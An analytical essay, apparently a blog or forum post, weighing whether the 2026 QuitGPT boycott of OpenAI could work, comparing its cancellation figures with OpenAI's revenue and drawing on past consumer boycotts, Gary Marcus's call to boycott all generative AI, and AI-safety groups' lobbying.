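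In February the organisers promised to stop the boycott once OpenAI's executives agreed to end all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to the fund opposing AI regulation. In the later interview they no longer mentioned Republicans in general, but they also wanted OpenAI to bar the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI could meet all these demands and keep building more powerful models as fast as before. Someone who fears extinction might still join to weaken OpenAI, or to stop its allies from blocking safety laws, but they would need their own reason to keep boycotting after the organisers' demands were met.

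The donation is also only loosely connected to subscriptions. It came from Brockman and his wife, not from OpenAI, so subscribers help fund such gifts mainly by raising the value of Brockman's stake in the company.

### Bregman's case

Rutger Bregman argued for the boycott on LinkedIn in February and then in an article that the Irish Examiner carried. He isn't against AI and uses it in his work every day. He thinks the most effective boycotts are narrow and easy. He thinks the campaign against Facebook failed because people who quit had to give up their friends and photos, whereas anyone can cancel ChatGPT in ten seconds and use something just as good.

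Bregman's main example was Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents boycotted the city's segregated buses for 381 days from December 1955. They had picked a single target, the bus company, and he thinks OpenAI is the equivalent target today.

That boycott was narrow but hard, since thousands of people had to walk to work or share cars for a year. It had an advantage that QuitGPT lacks, because Black passengers made up about three quarters of the bus company's riders. Even so, the company couldn't end segregation by giving in. When it tried to stop enforcing the rules in April 1956, a state judge ordered it to continue. The boycott ended in December, after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated buses.

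Nick Laing shared Bregman's LinkedIn post on the EA Forum as a "strong case" for boycotting ChatGPT. Michael Dickens objected in *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt* that Bregman had given only one example, a boycott against segregation, and no evidence that it had done much to end segregation. Laing changed "strong" to "decent". Dickens had no firm view on whether Bregman was wrong. He wouldn't discourage anyone from joining the ChatGPT boycott, because he thinks lower revenue for OpenAI is good for the world.

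ElliotTep pointed to an older forum post arguing that people can justify almost anything by picking the right social movement from history. Bregman's article later added two more successes, the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, but these don't answer the objection. To test his theory, he would also need to count the narrow, easy boycotts that failed, which are much harder to find because most people have forgotten them.

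Laing said activists knew from experience that picking one thing to win often works. David Manheim replied that activists have an incentive to believe this, so it could become received wisdom without being true. Laing thought this was too cynical and described a campaign his wife had led in northern Uganda against spirits sold in plastic sachets for about 15 cents. Over three years, churches, mosques, charities and local officials got the sachets banned in their district, and the cheapest drink there now costs twice as much. This is a good example of a narrow campaign that worked, but it did so by changing the law, without having to persuade drinkers to boycott anything.

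Bregman also argued that OpenAI was fragile. Its share of the chatbot market had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year, and he expected it to lose $14 billion in 2026. But a company can lose market share and still gain customers if the market grows fast enough. For example, 45% of 200 customers is 90, which is more than 69% of 100. OpenAI's annualized revenue has roughly doubled since the spring, from about $24 billion to $50 billion.

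He was right that OpenAI depends on investors, who did become harder to persuade in the autumn. But OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is still raising money. Losing a few hundred thousand subscribers won't bring down a company that can survive a shortfall of that size.

### How many people cancelled

Early in the campaign, more than 17,000 people had signed pledges on QuitGPT's website saying they had cancelled or would cancel their subscriptions, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. A larger figure of 700,000 supporters, which Futurism reported in February, spread more widely. Andreas Jessen explained on the EA Forum that the website offered several boxes to tick, only one of which was for having cancelled a subscription, and that as far as he could tell, the total included anyone who had ticked any of them.

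By March 2 the total had risen to 1.5 million, which included people who had only shared messages about the boycott, according to *Cancel ChatGPT* (Farrant, 2026). It soon passed 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. In June it was four million, based partly on counts of social media shares, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

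Writers sometimes mistook these supporters for lost customers. Bhargava (2026) wrote in *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* that more than 2.5 million people had chosen to delete ChatGPT and switch. Psst.org introduced its interview with the organisers by saying the campaign had moved over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. In the interview, the organisers claimed 4.5 million supporters but estimated they had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. Psst.org hadn't verified either of the organisers' numbers.

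The table compares these figures with OpenAI's current revenue of $50 billion a year, assuming that everyone had been on the $20 plan.

| | People | Revenue lost per year | Share of OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations QuitGPT says it caused | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.1% |
| Cancellations needed to cut revenue by 1% | 2.1 million | $500 million | 1% |
| All of QuitGPT's supporters, if each had paid and cancelled | 4.5 million | $1.1 billion | 2.2% |

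The organisers also said the cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no public share price, so nobody could have observed such a fall. The figure is about 31 times $48 million, and OpenAI's valuation was close to 31 times its revenue at the time, so they probably multiplied $48 million by that ratio. The ratio is an average over all of OpenAI's revenue, and the effect of losing these particular customers may be very different.

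ChatGPT kept growing, from over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to more than 900 million in early March and 1.2 billion by the end of September. At the average growth rate between March and September, new users would have replaced all 4.5 million QuitGPT supporters in about three days. ChatGPT also passed 100 million paying subscribers, and 200,000 is 0.2% of that. It might have grown slightly faster without the boycott, but the published totals are far too rough to show a difference that small.

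Other signs of success are hard to interpret. Claude reached the top of Apple's US download chart in early March, which shows that many people tried it, but plenty of them may have kept ChatGPT. The organisers said uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by almost 600% after the Pentagon deal, to almost seven times the usual number, but they didn't give that number. Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, so some of those people may still be paying.

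The best evidence that the boycott achieved something is OpenAI's response. OpenAI revised its agreement with the Pentagon, adding what Dazed described as apparently stronger guarantees against domestic surveillance, and according to QuitGPT's organisers, Altman told his staff that he had handled the deal badly. Dazed wondered whether the revision was meant to appease the people deleting the app. It may have been, but OpenAI might have made the same changes without the boycott, because it also faced hostile press coverage, comparisons with Anthropic and pressure from employees, to which the organisers gave some of the credit.

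### What happened to other boycotts

Researchers have found that publicity often matters more than lost sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of press coverage and when their sales or reputation were already declining. QuitGPT got the coverage, and OpenAI's reputation was poor, but its sales were rising quickly.

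Political boycotts can also lead opponents of the boycott to buy more. In 2020 some Americans boycotted Goya, a food company, after its chief executive praised Trump. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, largely because people in strongly Republican areas bought its food for the first time. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

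The same researchers found a very different result for Bud Light, which conservatives boycotted in 2023 after it worked with a transgender influencer. Its sales fell by more than a quarter over the first three months and didn't recover much for the rest of the year. Many of its regular drinkers were conservative, and they could pick up another light beer from the same shelf.

Two EA Forum users disagreed about how partisan QuitGPT should be. David_R supported the boycott and strongly disliked Trump's movement, but was put off when the campaign led with Brockman's donation. David_R thought this made the campaign needlessly partisan, and that OpenAI's willingness to enable authoritarianism was a better reason to leave. titotal replied that people need a strong motive to keep up a boycott, that dislike of Trump was an obvious one, and that an appeal designed to avoid giving offence wouldn't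 motivate anyone.

For a boycott, titotal is probably right. QuitGPT's website described ChatGPT's users as mostly young and progressive, which makes them more like Bud Light's drinkers than Goya's new customers. Lucy Atkinson, an advertising professor quoted by MediaPost, thinks boycotts work best when customers have good alternatives, and ChatGPT's users do. But Bud Light drinkers faced pressure from friends, whereas a ChatGPT subscription is private.

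The same framing is a bigger problem for people who want laws to make AI safer, because they will need Republican votes. *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* aimed to build on polls in which majorities of both parties wanted a careful approach to AI. A campaign that began by demanding an end to donations to Republicans can't easily do that.

Bud Light's customers could also hurt it directly, because it earns its money from people who drink beer. OpenAI earns most of its money from organisations, so one of QuitGPT's smaller efforts, a petition at the University of Edinburgh, may be better suited to it. One supporter there gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than $1 million a year. About 4,000 people on the $20-a-month plan pay that much in a year, so if the university agreed, OpenAI would lose at least as much revenue per signature as it would from eight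 cancelled subscriptions.

### Boycotting every company

QuitGPT told people to switch to other chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, but Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, wants people to boycott the whole industry. He made his case on September 9, 2026, just after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A hundred million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

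Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, doesn't share that fear, because he thinks humans are too resilient and too spread out for machines to wipe out. He does worry about AI-designed diseases, wars that start from AI-generated lies, and attacks on power grids and other infrastructure. He thinks today's models are dangerous because they are unreliable, not because they are too clever. He wants companies to stop building them, or at least to stop releasing them, until people can trust them to follow instructions. He would end the boycott if the companies reformed.

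It's hard to say when that would be. Anyone can check whether Brockman has made another donation, but people could argue for years about whether a model is reliable enough. A company facing a demand for reliability may reasonably doubt that its customers would ever come back.

A boycott of all AI companies would also be broad and difficult. People couldn't switch to a rival, so they would have to give up something they use every day, and some would find that as hard as quitting Facebook. Safety researchers would lose the most, for the same reasons that many of them now pay. But a boycott of OpenAI alone would mostly move money to its competitors, which would do little good unless they are much safer.

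Marcus called a boycott a last resort because he had lost faith in the American government. When he testified to the Senate in 2023, the senators seemed to want to act, but they never voted on anything substantial. He expected people to object that China would carry on regardless, and answered that it was time to make a deal with China. But only governments can make that deal. If the boycott works by forcing a reluctant government to act, it is a form of lobbying, and he would have to show that it works better than ordinary lobbying.

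### What campaign groups ask for

Groups that campaign against dangerous AI mostly ask supporters to do political work. PauseAI's *Take action* suggests actions such as emailing politicians, protesting, handing out flyers, signing petitions and donating. It says the most important thing a persuasive person can do is convince someone in government to work towards a global pause. ControlAI's *Ways to take action* similarly advises contacting representatives and talking to journalists. Neither list includes cancelling a subscription. The Center for AI Safety offers *Reach Your Officials About AI*, a tool that drafts a message and sends it to the user's representatives.

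PauseAI has little reason to object to subscriptions, given its position. According to its *FAQ*, the group wants to stop the development of more powerful general-purpose systems, and almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal. It argues that market dynamics push companies to sacrifice safety, so governments have to step in. The designer of MIRI's march page, who wasn't speaking for MIRI, similarly saw little sense in a protest asking AI companies to stop on their own.

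A law has advantages over a boycott. It applies to every company at once, including those with loyal customers, and covers sales to businesses as well as to the public. It also doesn't depend on millions of people staying angry. But it may never pass, which is Marcus's complaint.

Individuals don't really have to choose between boycotting and lobbying, because cancelling takes ten seconds by Bregman's estimate and they can still write to a politician afterwards. Organisers and donors do have to choose, because a campaign needs staff, publicity and money. Laing wanted effective altruists to consider funding QuitGPT in the hope of harming or reforming OpenAI, though he thought Open Philanthropy probably couldn't because of its ties to Anthropic. Whether the campaign is worth funding depends on which of those results the money would achieve, since harming OpenAI might just help Google, while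 a reform could last.

For people who want safety laws, the most useful reform would be ending the $125 million fund used to attack politicians who support those laws. QuitGPT has demanded this since February. A boycott that ended the fund would make it easier to lobby for safety laws, even if it never cost OpenAI enough money to delay a model.
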